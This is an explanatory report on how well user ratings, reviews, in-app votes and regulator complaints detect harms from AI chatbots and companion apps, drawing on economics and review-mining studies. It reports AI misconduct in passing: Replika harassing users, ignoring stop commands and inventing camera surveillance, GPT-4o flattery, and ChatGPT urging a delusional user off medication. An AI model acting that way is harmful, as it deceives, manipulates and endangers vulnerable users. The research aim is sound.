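# User ratings and public feedback as a safety signal for AI products

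## What ratings measure and what a safety signal must do

User feedback on AI products includes the stars and written reviews in app stores, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons inside chatbots, complaints to government agencies, and posts on social media and forums. The products range from general chatbots and image generators to "companion" apps that play the part of a friend or partner. Companies collect feedback mostly to learn what customers like and to attract new customers. Regulators, researchers and careful buyers would like to use it to find out which products hurt people. How well it serves that purpose depends partly on who may give feedback and what happens to it afterwards.

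### The channels

A star rating is a score from one to five. According to Apple's *About Ratings and Reviews*, only people who downloaded an app through the App Store can rate it. Google's *Ratings & Review on the Play Store* lets people review anything they have purchased or rented from Google Play. Anyone who visits the app's page sees the average. The rating measures satisfaction, or roughly whether the app did what the rater hoped. Neither store asks raters whether the app harmed them or anybody else.

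Review text comes from the same people as ratings and has the same readers, but the writer chooses the subject. Google also shows developers each reviewer's language, country, device model and operating system version, which the public does not see. Its posting rules forbid reviews on behalf of others, as well as social commentary and anything else irrelevant to the consumer experience. Read literally, the first rule would stop a parent who had never used a chatbot from describing its effects on their child. Someone whose photograph a stranger uploaded to an image generator has no consumer experience to describe.

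In-product feedback is usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beneath a chatbot's answer. Any user can vote, and normally only the developer sees the result. Users rate a single reply, often within seconds of reading it, so the vote records whether that reply pleased them at that moment. Developers can summarise the votes as a positivity rate, the share of rated conversations that received a thumbs-up.

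People can complain to authorities such as the US Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general or European data protection agencies. They need not be customers, and the agency typically asks what happened, who was responsible and what harm resulted. Outsiders seldom see the full complaint unless the agency publishes it or acts on it. App stores also run channels for legal notices. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires, describes a site called Content Reports that handles notices of illegal content and orders from national authorities. Content Reports is separate from the review page, so an app can keep a high rating while notices about it accumulate.

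Public posts have the fewest restrictions. Anyone can write one, including a victim who never used the product, and anyone can read it, though the platform's ranking determines how many people do. Posters also don't have to answer a set question. A post may include screenshots of an entire exchange, which makes it more useful than most reviews, or it may be a joke or a third-hand story.

### From individual scores to a displayed figure

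An app's displayed rating depends on several choices by the store. Apple's *Ratings and reviews overview* describes a single summary rating for each country or region. If a customer rates an app again, the new rating replaces the old one. The summary rating appears only when the app has enough submissions in that country, and Apple does not say how many are enough.

Developers on the App Store can reset an app's summary rating when they release a new version. According to Apple's *Reset an app summary rating*, the reset applies worldwide and the developer can't undo it after the release. Written reviews stay up, and the product page shows a notice of the reset until enough new ratings arrive. Apple's developer pages don't mention weighting ratings by age, so if a developer never resets the summary rating, old ratings stay in it along with new ones.

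Until mid-2017, Apple's App Store automatically reset an app's displayed rating with every update. Using two years of App Store data, the economist Ben Leyden found that after Apple made the reset optional, developers updated about 35% more often, from once every seven weeks to roughly once every five and a half. The old rule had held back bug fixes as well as new features, and highly rated apps had the most to lose from an update. A rating that covered only the current version was more informative about present dangers, but it gave developers a reason to postpone repairs.

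Google's store displayed a lifetime average until 2019, when it switched to a figure that gives recent ratings more influence, as GamesIndustry.biz's *Google Play ratings system overhauled to account for recent scores* reported. Google published no formula. Its current guidance for developers, *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews*, confirms the weighting, which doesn't apply to apps with very few ratings, and adds that ratings don't start over with a new version. Developers see the lifetime average alongside the public figure.

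The rating a user sees can also depend on their country and device. In *Making Ratings and Reviews better for users and developers*, Google Play product managers Grinsted, Lin and Koh (2021) announced that phone users would see ratings from their own country, and that users of tablets, watches and other devices would later see ratings for their type of device. They gave the example of a bug in one country that had lowered an app's rating everywhere. The device-specific ratings were planned for early 2022 but arrived later. Two people looking up the same chatbot on the same day may therefore see different ratings that are both correct.

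The stores also influence which scores come in. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* allows developers to prompt each user for a rating up to three times in 365 days, and advises them to ask when users are most likely to be satisfied, such as after finishing a task or a level. It also recommends a visible support contact, so that developers can resolve problems that might otherwise lead to poor reviews. This is sensible customer service, and it moves some complaints out of public view.

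A Play Store bug in 2026 indicated how much the prompts matter. AppFollow, which sells review-tracking tools, reports in its incident log *Google Play Ratings and Review drop down* (2026) that some Android apps lost up to 60–80% of their usual ratings and reviews from about April 21. The missing ones were mostly positive. According to AppFollow's *Google confirms Play Store bug causing review drops, fix coming May 5th* (2026), Google's remedy was to make the review dialogue appear again. This suggests that most feedback for the worst-affected apps had been coming from people who answered a prompt, and that those people were happier than the ones who went to the store page unasked.

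### What counts as a safety signal

The term "safety signal" comes from the regulation of medicines. *Signal management*, a guidance page from the European Medicines Agency, defines a safety signal as information on an adverse event that a medicine may have caused and that requires further investigation. A signal doesn't establish that the medicine caused the event, because the patient's illness or another drug may explain it.

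A safety signal for an AI product is information that raises or lowers the estimated probability that the product is causing harm, and that arrives in time to act on. A lot of feedback doesn't meet this definition. For example, if harmful and harmless apps get one-star ratings equally often, a one-star rating doesn't change the probability that an app is harmful.

Signals that carry information still differ in quality. The first measure of quality is sensitivity, the share of harmful products or harmful events that a signal detects. A false alarm is a warning about a product that is not causing the harm in question. Lowering the threshold for a warning catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. The CDC, the US public health agency, uses the same ideas in its framework for evaluating systems that detect disease outbreaks, and notes that investigating false alarms can be expensive.

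False alarms weigh most heavily when harmful products are uncommon. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 AI apps cause some serious harm, and that a rule based on reviews flags 8 of those 10 together with 5% of the 990 harmless apps. Sensitivity is 80%, which sounds good. But the rule flags about 58 apps, and some 50 of them are harmless. An investigator who follows up every flag will find a real problem about one time in seven. (The CDC's name for that proportion is "predictive value positive".)

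Delay is the time between the start of the harm and a usable warning. App stores cause some of it. Google generally holds new ratings and reviews for around 24 hours to check for suspicious activity, and for longer if it finds any. That is much shorter than the weeks or months a user may need to realise that something went wrong.

Finally, a safety signal must identify the cause of a problem. A falling average rating could mean that a chatbot has begun giving dangerous advice, or that its price went up. Developers have good tools for telling these apart, because Google lets them break ratings down by country, language, app version, device and mobile operator. Google also sorts English-language reviews by topics such as design, speed, stability, usability and privacy, but has no topic for injury or dangerous advice. The public has fewer tools. Android Authority's *Google Play Store just lost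 one of the handiest review filters* (2026) reported that readers of reviews gained a keyword search in April 2026 but lost the option to filter by their own phone model.

### Qualities that users can and cannot judge

Users can't report what they don't know. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can assess by inspection before purchase, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can assess only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge even after purchase.

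*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that economists have since used "credence" in two senses. In one, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it. For example, buyers who want dolphin-safe tuna can't tell by taste whether the fishing crew harmed dolphins. In the other, buyers can observe the benefit of what they got but don't know what they needed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car owner who can tell that a repair fixed the engine, but not whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it too.

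A chatbot has search, experience and credence qualities. Price and supported languages are search qualities. Speed, tone and a tendency to crash are experience qualities, which show up within days of use. Whether the company keeps private conversations longer than it promises is a credence quality, as in the tuna example. Medical advice is closer to the car repair example. A user who asks whether a chest pain needs a doctor and is told it doesn't may feel relieved and never learn whether the answer was right. A cardiologist could judge the same answer at once, so whether something is a credence quality depends on the user as well as the product.

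Ratings suit experience qualities best, because the rater has observed what the next buyer wants to know. With credence qualities, the rater is guessing too. Dulleck and colleagues tested related ideas in a laboratory market with 936 participants, in which sellers knew what each buyer needed and buyers did not. Making sellers liable for insufficient quality had a large effect on how well the market worked, while letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect. Reputation in that experiment meant a buyer's own memory of a seller, so the experiment did not test public ratings, which pool many people's experience. However, pooling helps little if none of those people could observe the quality in question.

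User ratings do not measure harm to third parties. Someone using an app that fabricates sexual images of real people may judge its quality accurately and be delighted with it, even though the app harms the people depicted.

### How an average dilutes a rare harm

Even a harm that every victim notices can vanish in an average. Suppose an app has *N* ratings, and that a fraction *h* of the raters suffer some harm and give one star where they would otherwise have given five. Each of them takes four stars off the total. There are *hN* such people, so the total falls by 4*hN*, and dividing by *N* gives the fall in the average:

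fall in average = 4*h*

If the app harms 1 rater in 200, *h* is 0.005 and the average falls by 0.02, say from 4.60 to 4.58. No reader would notice that change, and a store that rounds to one decimal place would show 4.6 both times.

| Share of raters harmed | Fall in average | New average (from 4.60) | Shown to one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.004 | 4.596 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.02 | 4.58 | 4.6 |
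| 1 in 40 | 0.10 | 4.50 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.20 | 4.40 | 4.4 |

The bottom row has a parallel in Google's practice. When Google Play prepared to switch to country and device ratings, Grinsted and colleagues promised to contact developers whose rating would shift by more than 0.2 stars in an important market. The notice concerned a change of display, not safety, but it suggests how large a shift the company thought worth a message. A harm would have to affect more than 1 rater in 20 to move a rating that much.

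For a plain average, 4*h* is also the most that harmed raters can lower the score. Someone who would have given three stars anyway lowers the total by only two. The formula also assumes that harmed users rate as often as everyone else, which they may not, and that nobody is inflating the score with fake reviews.

Old ratings dilute the effect further. If the harm begins with an update, and ratings given since then make up a share *w* of the weight in the displayed figure, the figure falls by 4*hw*. An app with 100,000 earlier ratings and 1,000 new ones has a *w* of about 1% in a lifetime average, so if *h* is 1 in 200, the figure drops by 0.0002. Google's recency weighting raises *w* by an amount that outsiders can't calculate. A reset on the App Store raises *w* to 1, which restores the full drop of 0.02. Splitting ratings by country similarly reduces dilution when a harm is confined to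 one country.

An analyst with the full data could detect smaller changes in the average than a shopper can, but would need many ratings to do so. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one star, it takes about 20,000 ratings before the update and 20,000 after it for a fall of 0.02 to be twice its standard error. The analyst still wouldn't know why the average fell. A new subscription fee would cause the same fall if it led 1 rater in 50 to give four stars instead of five.

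### Four views

People who trust the market argue that ratings push sellers to fix bad products, because buyers avoid products that are rated badly. Others look to the text of complaints, where a few detailed accounts may give early warning of a harm that doesn't show in the average rating. Advocates of independent testing, in which people other than the seller and ordinary users evaluate a product against set criteria, hold that many harms can't be found any other way. The most pessimistic view is that user approval sometimes rises with harm, because some products please people in ways that are bad for them or for others.

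## The view that ratings discipline the market

If the market view is right, ratings discipline sellers and so protect people even if no regulator reads them. Its proponents think online reviews have largely solved a problem that economists have studied since 1970.

### The lemons problem

George Akerlof described the problem using the market for used cars. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, while the other half are "lemons" worth $4,000. Owners know which kind they have but buyers don't, so a buyer will offer at most the average, $7,000. If the owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they won't sell. Buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price falls to $4,000. No good cars are sold, even though a sale at $9,000 would have left both buyer and seller better off.

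The same could happen to safety features in AI products. If parents can't tell which companion apps have good protections for children, they won't pay extra for those protections, and a developer who spends money on them will struggle to compete with one who doesn't. Economists and policymakers have long used this reasoning to justify licensing, safety warnings and compulsory labels.

In their 2015 Cato Unbound essay *The End of Asymmetric Information*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok argued that buyers now often know about as much as sellers. Used-car buyers can look up a car's mileage and accident history. Past customers can easily review sellers on sites such as Yelp and Amazon, and cheating is less profitable when it ruins a seller's reputation. Cowen and Tabarrok also pointed to Silk Road, an online market for illegal goods, where ratings supported millions of dollars of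 trade even though buyers could not go to court. Once an information gap has closed, a rule meant to fix it no longer has much benefit but still has costs. They therefore proposed that more regulations expire automatically unless lawmakers renew them.

*How the Internet, the Sharing Economy, and Reputational Feedback Mechanisms* (Thierer, Koopman and colleagues, 2016) went further and concluded that unequal information no longer justifies intervention. Thierer and colleagues argue that established firms often capture regulators and use the rules to keep out competitors, as with taxi permits. Companies can also make money by closing information gaps, as Carfax does by selling car histories and Underwriters Laboratories does by certifying that appliances are safe.

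Their main example of learning by trial and error is Airbnb, which arranged about two million bookings before a guest ransacked a host's home. The company then doubled its support staff and introduced $50,000 of cover for hosts, soon raised to $1 million. In 2013 it had about six million guests and paid only 700 claims from hosts. Thierer and colleagues would leave the remaining harm to product liability, insurance and contracts. These apply after something has gone wrong, whereas rules written in advance also block products that would have been harmless. However, the Airbnb figures cover damage that hosts can hardly miss, so they are weak evidence of how well trial and error handles hidden harms.

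Neither group of authors thinks reputation can entirely replace the law. Cowen and Tabarrok credit legislation with much of the improvement in the used-car market. Tampering with an odometer became a US federal felony in 1972, and since 1986 sellers have had to record the mileage whenever a car changes hands. App reviews have no such official record to support them.

Other economists replied in the same magazine, Cato Unbound. In *It's Not the End of Regulation* (2015), Joshua Gans suspected that the new technologies would create regulatory roles of their own. Jeffrey Ely objected in *Let's Hope Not* (2015) that better information is not necessarily shared more equally. Chatbots are an example of this, because the developer sees all the thumbs-down votes and the public normally sees none.

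### Evidence from eBay and restaurants

The claim that reputation affects sellers' income has experimental support. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment with a postcard dealer whose account had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. The dealer sorted vintage postcards into matched pairs of lots and offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new accounts. Over 198 pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts 56%. The researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, though the 95% confidence interval just included zero. They also couldn't rule out that loyal customers explained some of the difference. Past customers made up 24% of the established account's bidders, counted lot by lot, and 11% of the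 new accounts'.

A smaller experiment by the same team gives less support to the idea that reviews warn buyers. The researchers gave some of the new accounts one or two negative comments complaining that the goods were not as described. Those accounts sold 14 of 35 lots, while similar accounts without complaints sold 16 of 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Resnick and colleagues suspected that most buyers looked only at the overall score without clicking through to the comments. They cited work by Luis Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it prominently in 2003.

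Michael Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) used Washington State tax records to measure how Yelp stars affect restaurants' revenue. Good restaurants tend to have both high ratings and high sales, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. Luca therefore used Yelp's rounding to the nearest half star. Restaurants with averages of 3.24 and 3.26 are nearly identical, but Yelp shows one as 3 stars and the other as 3.5. He compared restaurants on either side of such thresholds and estimated that an extra star raises revenue by 5–9%. The effect came entirely from independent restaurants, not chains. This suggests that reviews matter most when buyers have no other reason to trust a brand, so they may matter more for an unknown companion app than for ChatGPT.

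An effect of 5–9% of revenue per star gives owners a good reason to care about ratings but little incentive to prevent rare harms. If Luca's result held for apps and for very small changes, a harm to 1 rater in 200 that lowered the average rating by 0.02 stars would cost the developer 0.1–0.18% of its revenue, which is less than many safeguards would cost.

In *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024), Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas asked more directly whether reviews reveal dangers. They compared Yelp reviews of New York restaurants with the violations that city health inspectors found over the next three months. They used a model to distinguish inspections that found a given violation from those that didn't, where guessing would be right half the time. Adding Yelp data to the letter grade on the restaurant's door raised the model's accuracy by 13 percentage points for hot food kept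 too cool and by 8 points for live cockroaches, but made no difference for two of the 20 most common violations. The model's highest accuracy was only 68%. Reviews revealed most about problems that diners experience themselves, and little about matters such as pesticide use or building materials.

Customers and owners both responded to what the reviews revealed. After low-star reviews with strong signs of poor hygiene, a restaurant's chance of being fully booked fell by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 19%. The hygiene content accounted for about half of that fall. Restaurants that were more visible on Yelp also committed fewer violations, but only of the kinds that reviews tend to expose. This is probably the best evidence for the market view, because it concerns health risks and shows sellers changing their behaviour. It also suggests sellers will neglect what customers can't see.

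### Releasing AI products in stages

AI developers make a related argument for "iterative deployment", which means releasing products in stages and learning from how people use them. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that laboratory testing can't reveal every way people will use or abuse a system, so learning from real-world use is a critical part of making it safe. The company did not present this as a substitute for testing, and reported spending more than six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it.

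OpenAI extended the argument to much more powerful systems in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single leap, which called for great caution with early models such as GPT-2. It now expects gradual improvement, with developers learning from each system how to make the next one safe. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. On this reasoning, a company that holds back a product until it seems perfect only postpones the surprises, and may then face them with a more capable system and more users.

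Like Thierer and colleagues, OpenAI favours trial and error, but its iterative deployment relies on the developer to correct faults rather than on customers leaving, as market discipline does. A developer can act faster than a market. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after users complained of flattery. But a developer will repair only the faults it looks for and considers worth fixing. Competition strengthens its motive if users would otherwise switch, but they have to notice the fault first. Iterative deployment also assumes that early mistakes will be small enough to recover from.

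### The ChatGPT protest of 2026

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon for classified work after its rival Anthropic declined the military's terms. Many ChatGPT users objected. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports, using estimates from the market-research firm Sensor Tower, that US uninstalls on Saturday, February 28 were 295% higher than the day before. One-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775% on Saturday, doubled on Sunday and rose by another 480% on Monday, to more than 5,000. Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time.

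OpenAI responded quickly. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement and promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. Supporters of free markets could welcome the episode. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Anthropic deserved praise for keeping to its ethics and business choices under government pressure, and the newspaper's report treated the surge in Claude downloads as consumers' verdict.

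The financial penalty is harder to judge. Lee put ChatGPT's US daily users only 2% below the previous week's level, and its worldwide daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cited Sensor Tower figures that put uninstalls 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. Part of that increase may reflect more people having the app. ChatGPT's share of users was also falling before the protest. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimated that it fell from 57% to 42% of US daily users among the top seven chatbot apps between August 2025 and February 2026. ChatGPT later returned to first place in Apple's US store, 9to5Mac reported, and Sensor Tower estimates that the app has since reached a billion monthly users, according to TechRound.

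The wave of one-star reviews was a false alarm about the safety of the app itself. The agreement covered classified government systems and did not make the consumer app's answers more dangerous. People who fear military AI or surveillance may reasonably refuse to support a company they think contributes to it, but a parent cannot use their ratings to judge whether the chatbot is safe for a child.

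The protest could also have hidden a real problem. Monday's 5,000 reviews and the daily percentages imply only about 50 one-star reviews on the Friday. If a fault in the app had begun to harm people that weekend and produced another 50 a day, those reviews would have doubled the daily count in a normal week but made up only 1% of Monday's total. An analyst could have filtered out reviews that mentioned the Pentagon, but someone looking only at the star rating could not.

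### What the argument needs

Reputation deters a company from cutting corners only if buyers are likely enough to find out. Suppose the company saves an amount *g* by leaving out a safeguard. Buyers discover the resulting harm with probability *d*, and the company then loses future profits worth *V*. Leaving out the safeguard is a bad bet when

*dV* > *g*

If the safeguard costs $1 million and discovery would cost $20 million, *d* has to be above 5%. Ratings can raise *d* a lot for faults that users can see, but *d* stays close to zero for a fault that nobody sees, and then even a company with a very valuable reputation has little reason to fix it.

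Reviews can reveal a harm only if someone writes an honest account of it. The user must be the person harmed, notice the harm, trace it to the product, survive it well enough to report it, and tell the truth. If each of these five conditions holds in half of all cases, independently of the others, about 3% of cases lead to an honest report. That may be enough for a popular product, because 10,000 harmed people would still produce about 300 reports. If one of the conditions is never met, there will be no honest reports, however many people are harmed.

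Honesty depends on the reviewer's motives, and the US Federal Trade Commission bans the sale and purchase of fake reviews partly for that reason. The other four conditions depend mainly on the type of harm:

| Harm | User notices | User traces it to the product | User is able to report it | User is the person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge after a cancelled subscription | Yes, on the bank statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
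| Insulting or obscene reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work lost in a crash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False reassurance about chest pain | Often not | Seldom | Not if it is fatal | Yes |
| Private chats kept longer than promised | No | No | Only if someone tells them | Yes |
| Fabricated sexual image of someone else | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Billing abuse and offensive output meet the conditions. A customer who finds an unexpected charge knows the amount and usually the company's name, and can post a review the same evening. A user who gets an obscene reply sees it on the screen and can convince other people with a screenshot. Developers can also reproduce and fix these faults. The case for relying on ratings and refunds is strong for such harms, provided they affect enough people to visibly change the score.

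Defenders of the market would send many of the other cases to court, as Thierer and colleagues propose. But people need some of the same knowledge to sue as to write a review. A woman who finds a fabricated image of herself online may not know which app produced it, and a patient who never learns that a chatbot's advice was wrong has no reason to sue.

A better reply is that users don't have to discover the harm themselves. The people who gave ChatGPT one star in March 2026 had learned of the Pentagon agreement from the news, and they reacted within a day. Buyers might react just as fast if a journalist, researcher or testing company found and published proof that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

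## The view that written complaints give early warning

Users' written reviews could also provide the first evidence of a hidden harm. People who favour reading complaints argue that a written account can be useful even when the harm is too rare to change the average star rating. If three strangers describe the same dangerous reply from the same chatbot, an investigator has a reason to test the chatbot, however many satisfied customers it has. Reviewers can also report problems that nobody thought to ask about.

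Warnings are hard to find because a popular app collects hundreds of thousands of reviews, and most are brief praise or complaints about price and crashes. Researchers therefore use software to pick out the few relevant ones, a technique called review mining.

### How researchers mined Replika's reviews

Replika, a companion app made by Luka, offers users a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched the app's reviews for reports that the chatbot had sexually harassed the user. Their Drexel University study followed the usual steps of review mining, which are collecting, filtering and classifying reviews, checking by hand, and comparing the result with another record.

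The researchers collected 154,315 English-language reviews from the US version of Google Play, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They discarded reviews of fewer than six tokens (words or parts of words), which gave too little context, and reviews of more than 68, which would have taken more resources to process. This removed 51,730 reviews, a third of the total. The long reviews they discarded may have been the most informative, since a reviewer needs space to explain what happened and when. The researchers then used sentiment-analysis software to pick out the reviews with a negative tone.

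To classify the remaining reviews, the team defined harassment as unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Two people applied this definition to 500 reviews and agreed almost every time. The researchers then had two OpenAI models label the same reviews and measured agreement with the human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-3.5 scored 0.80 and GPT-4 scored 0.84. They used GPT-3.5 for the full set because it was much cheaper.

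GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 reviews. People read all of them and rejected 240, or 23%, as mistakes.

| Stage | Reviews remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected from Google Play | 154,315 |
| Neither very short nor very long | 102,585 |
| Negative in tone | 35,105 |
| Flagged by GPT-3.5 | 1,040 |
| Confirmed by human readers | 800 |

Nobody checked the 34,065 negative reviews that the model did not flag. If 1% of those also described harassment, the study missed about 340 cases. The figure of 800 is therefore a minimum, and the sensitivity of the procedure is unknown.

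The confirmed reviews contained details that a star rating can't convey. In 177 of them, the chatbot persisted with sexual behaviour, often after the user had objected. Another 106 described unwanted photo exchanges, and 93 accused the app of using sexual content to sell subscriptions. For example, some users received a blurred image followed by an offer of a paid plan. In 85 reviews, a safety measure such as downvoting, a stop command or a relationship setting had failed. One reviewer had set the relationship to "brother" to avoid advances but still received them. A developer could check each of these faults. However, 317 reviews were too vague to place in any pattern.

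Some reviews also got facts wrong. Several users believed that Replika's staff were watching them through their phone cameras, in some cases because the chatbot had said so. Namvarpour and colleagues think the chatbot probably made this up. Those reviews are much better evidence of what the chatbot told people than of surveillance.

The last step, comparing the complaints with another record, was the hardest because no official log of Replika's behaviour exists. The team instead plotted the monthly share of reviews that reported harassment against a timeline of changes to the app. Complaints began in 2017 and became more common after Replika moved to more capable language models in 2020. They rose sharply around September 2022, when the app's avatars started sending selfies, and peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews that December, when male avatars began sending erotic ones. (The paper's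 text dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end in October 2023 and its timeline points to 2022.) Publicity can't explain the peak, because the press didn't take up the story until early 2023. After Italy's data protection agency barred Replika from using Italian users' data, Luka restricted sexual features, and complaints fell.

The 800 reviews would barely have changed the app's star rating, because they were about 1 in 193 of those collected. Even if each rating had been four stars lower than it otherwise would have been, the app's average would have fallen by only 0.02 stars, and the average of new ratings in the peak month by at most 0.12.

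A warning was available up to five years before Replika made headlines, but it is less certain that anyone would have recognised it. Namvarpour and colleagues knew to look for sexual harassment because journalists had already reported it, and they included that category in their instructions to GPT-3.5. An analyst in 2018 would have had far fewer complaints and no particular reason to search for that harm. The early complaints also concerned a simpler chatbot that couldn't yet send erotic selfies, so they gave no warning of some of what happened in 2022.

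### What a search of negative reviews misses

The Drexel team kept only negative reviews and did not search the other 67,480 for harassment. That was a reasonable way to study complaints, but it can miss users who like an app and mention a serious fault in passing, because sentiment software has to give each review a single label. One review that passed the filter called the app good before asking that it stop swearing and "abusing sexually". If it had been slightly more positive, the filter might have excluded it.

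Searching only negative reviews also misses people who enjoy the feature that worries researchers. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of AI companion apps, counted mentions of potentially manipulative design separately in positive and negative Google Play reviews. Some reviewers praised companions for seeming human, including one who wrote that Replika "feels your emotions". Someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may well write such a review.

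Finally, negative reviews alone can't show how users' opinions differ. Some Replika users wanted sexual conversation, so a change that protected others could take away something they valued. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that their data may overrepresent bad experiences, and recommend that later studies include positive and neutral reviews. An analyst could avoid most of these problems by searching every review for the harm and recording each review's tone separately.

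### Searches across many AI apps

A search that doesn't begin with a known harm might seem better suited to early warning. AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025), in *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, used a language model to identify what reviewers were discussing. They started with 4.2 million Google Play reviews and removed those that predated an app's generative features, contained three words or fewer, or gave no specific reason for the user's opinion. That left 1,035,342 reviews of 171 apps. For each category of app, the model drew ten main topics from a sample of reviews and then assigned one to every review. People checked 4,353 of the model's assignments while the researchers compared set-ups, and the best set-up was right 91% of the time.

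Most of the dissatisfaction had little to do with AI. Reviews about the generative features averaged 4.2 stars, while reviews about other matters, such as price and technical faults, averaged 2.8. Users who complained about content rules usually wanted fewer of them. The most common complaint about filters, mentioned in 29% of the relevant reviews, was that they blocked harmless requests. Only 6% said that moderation let inappropriate material through. A developer that simply followed the majority of complaints would weaken its safeguards.

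The method is poor at finding rare harms. A problem that appears in 1 review in 200 is unlikely to become one of ten main topics, and a review that mentions it alongside something else gets only one label. AlMulla and colleagues also dropped categories with fewer than 1,000 informative reviews, because the topics in them overlapped too much. One was Health & Fitness, where both app stores list Replika. Analysts can search for a rare harm if they know what it is, but if they let software find the topics, they will mainly see common ones.

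Reading a sample by hand partly solves this problem. AlMulla and colleagues labelled one of their topics "Emotional Connection". Its reviews were 95% positive, but about 6% of those the researchers sampled and read raised concerns such as addiction or isolation. In samples from different years, early reviews focused on the novelty of a chatbot companion and later ones increasingly on dependence. An early-warning system should catch this kind of gradual change, and here detecting it required human readers as well as software.

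Privacy complaints are rarer still. Shah, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing User Reviews to Identify User Concerns Around Permissions in AI Apps*, searched 16.1 million reviews for objections to apps that ask for access to contacts, location or other personal data. They had too few labelled examples to train a classifier, so they asked GPT-4 to write 550 reviews about security and 100 about permissions, and looked for real reviews that resembled them. The resulting classifiers found 20,622 reviews about security or privacy, or 0.13% of the total, and 6,532 about permissions. In testing, the permission classifier was 82% accurate and detected 87% of the relevant reviews.

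Those scores come from tests on only 100 reviews, half of them relevant. The published scores imply that the security classifier wrongly flagged about one in five of the unrelated test reviews. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged around three million reviews in the full collection, but it flagged only 20,622. The test reviews were evidently unlike the rest, so the scores are a poor guide to how many of the 6,532 permission complaints are genuine. Reading a random sample of the flagged reviews would be more useful, because it would measure the mistakes directly.

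Sorathiya and Ginde (2026), in *Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews*, surveyed 37 studies of this kind, which covered between 500 and 626 million reviews each. Most concentrated on privacy and security. Safety, which Sorathiya and Ginde define as physical or psychological harm to users, received much less attention, as did fairness and accountability. They suspect researchers have chosen the concerns that are easiest to measure. If so, review mining is least developed for the harms that matter most here.

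### Complaints about ChatGPT to the US government

People who write to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually believe that something went seriously wrong. In 2025, Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* described 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC had received over the previous year and released under a freedom-of-information request. Some were about subscriptions that were hard to cancel, or scam sites that imitated ChatGPT. One person said the chatbot's instructions had made a puppy sick, and another said its cleaning advice had caused skin burns.

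The most disturbing complaints concerned mental health. In March 2025, a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and was telling him that his parents were dangerous. She went to the FTC after failing to find a phone number for OpenAI. A user in Virginia described going more than 24 hours without sleep after the chatbot presented an assassination plot as real. Google bars Play Store reviews written on behalf of others, so a search of reviews there would probably have missed the mother's account.

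FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reported on a separate release of about 200 complaints against OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other major AI companies. Many were about usage limits and absent customer service. Some people had confused xAI with unrelated cryptocurrency services. Others reported distress because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, a model they relied on for support. A simple count of complaints about psychological harm would therefore include people distressed by losing access to a chatbot as well as those harmed by using one.

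Neither outlet could verify the complaints, because the FTC had removed the names. Complaints are particularly hard to verify when the alleged harm is a delusion. One person accused OpenAI of stealing a "soulprint" and using it to update ChatGPT. The accusation can't be literally true, but the complaint may still be a sign that someone was unwell and that long conversations with the chatbot had played a part. A reader can't tell from it whether the chatbot caused the illness, worsened it or merely featured in it.

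A better form can resolve some of this uncertainty. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through a survey. The survey had a separate version for relatives and partners, which asked about the affected person's age, which chatbots they used, whether they had described the AI as conscious, and how their behaviour changed afterwards. The answers are still unconfirmed, but they let researchers compare cases and check whether the chatbot use came before the change in behaviour.

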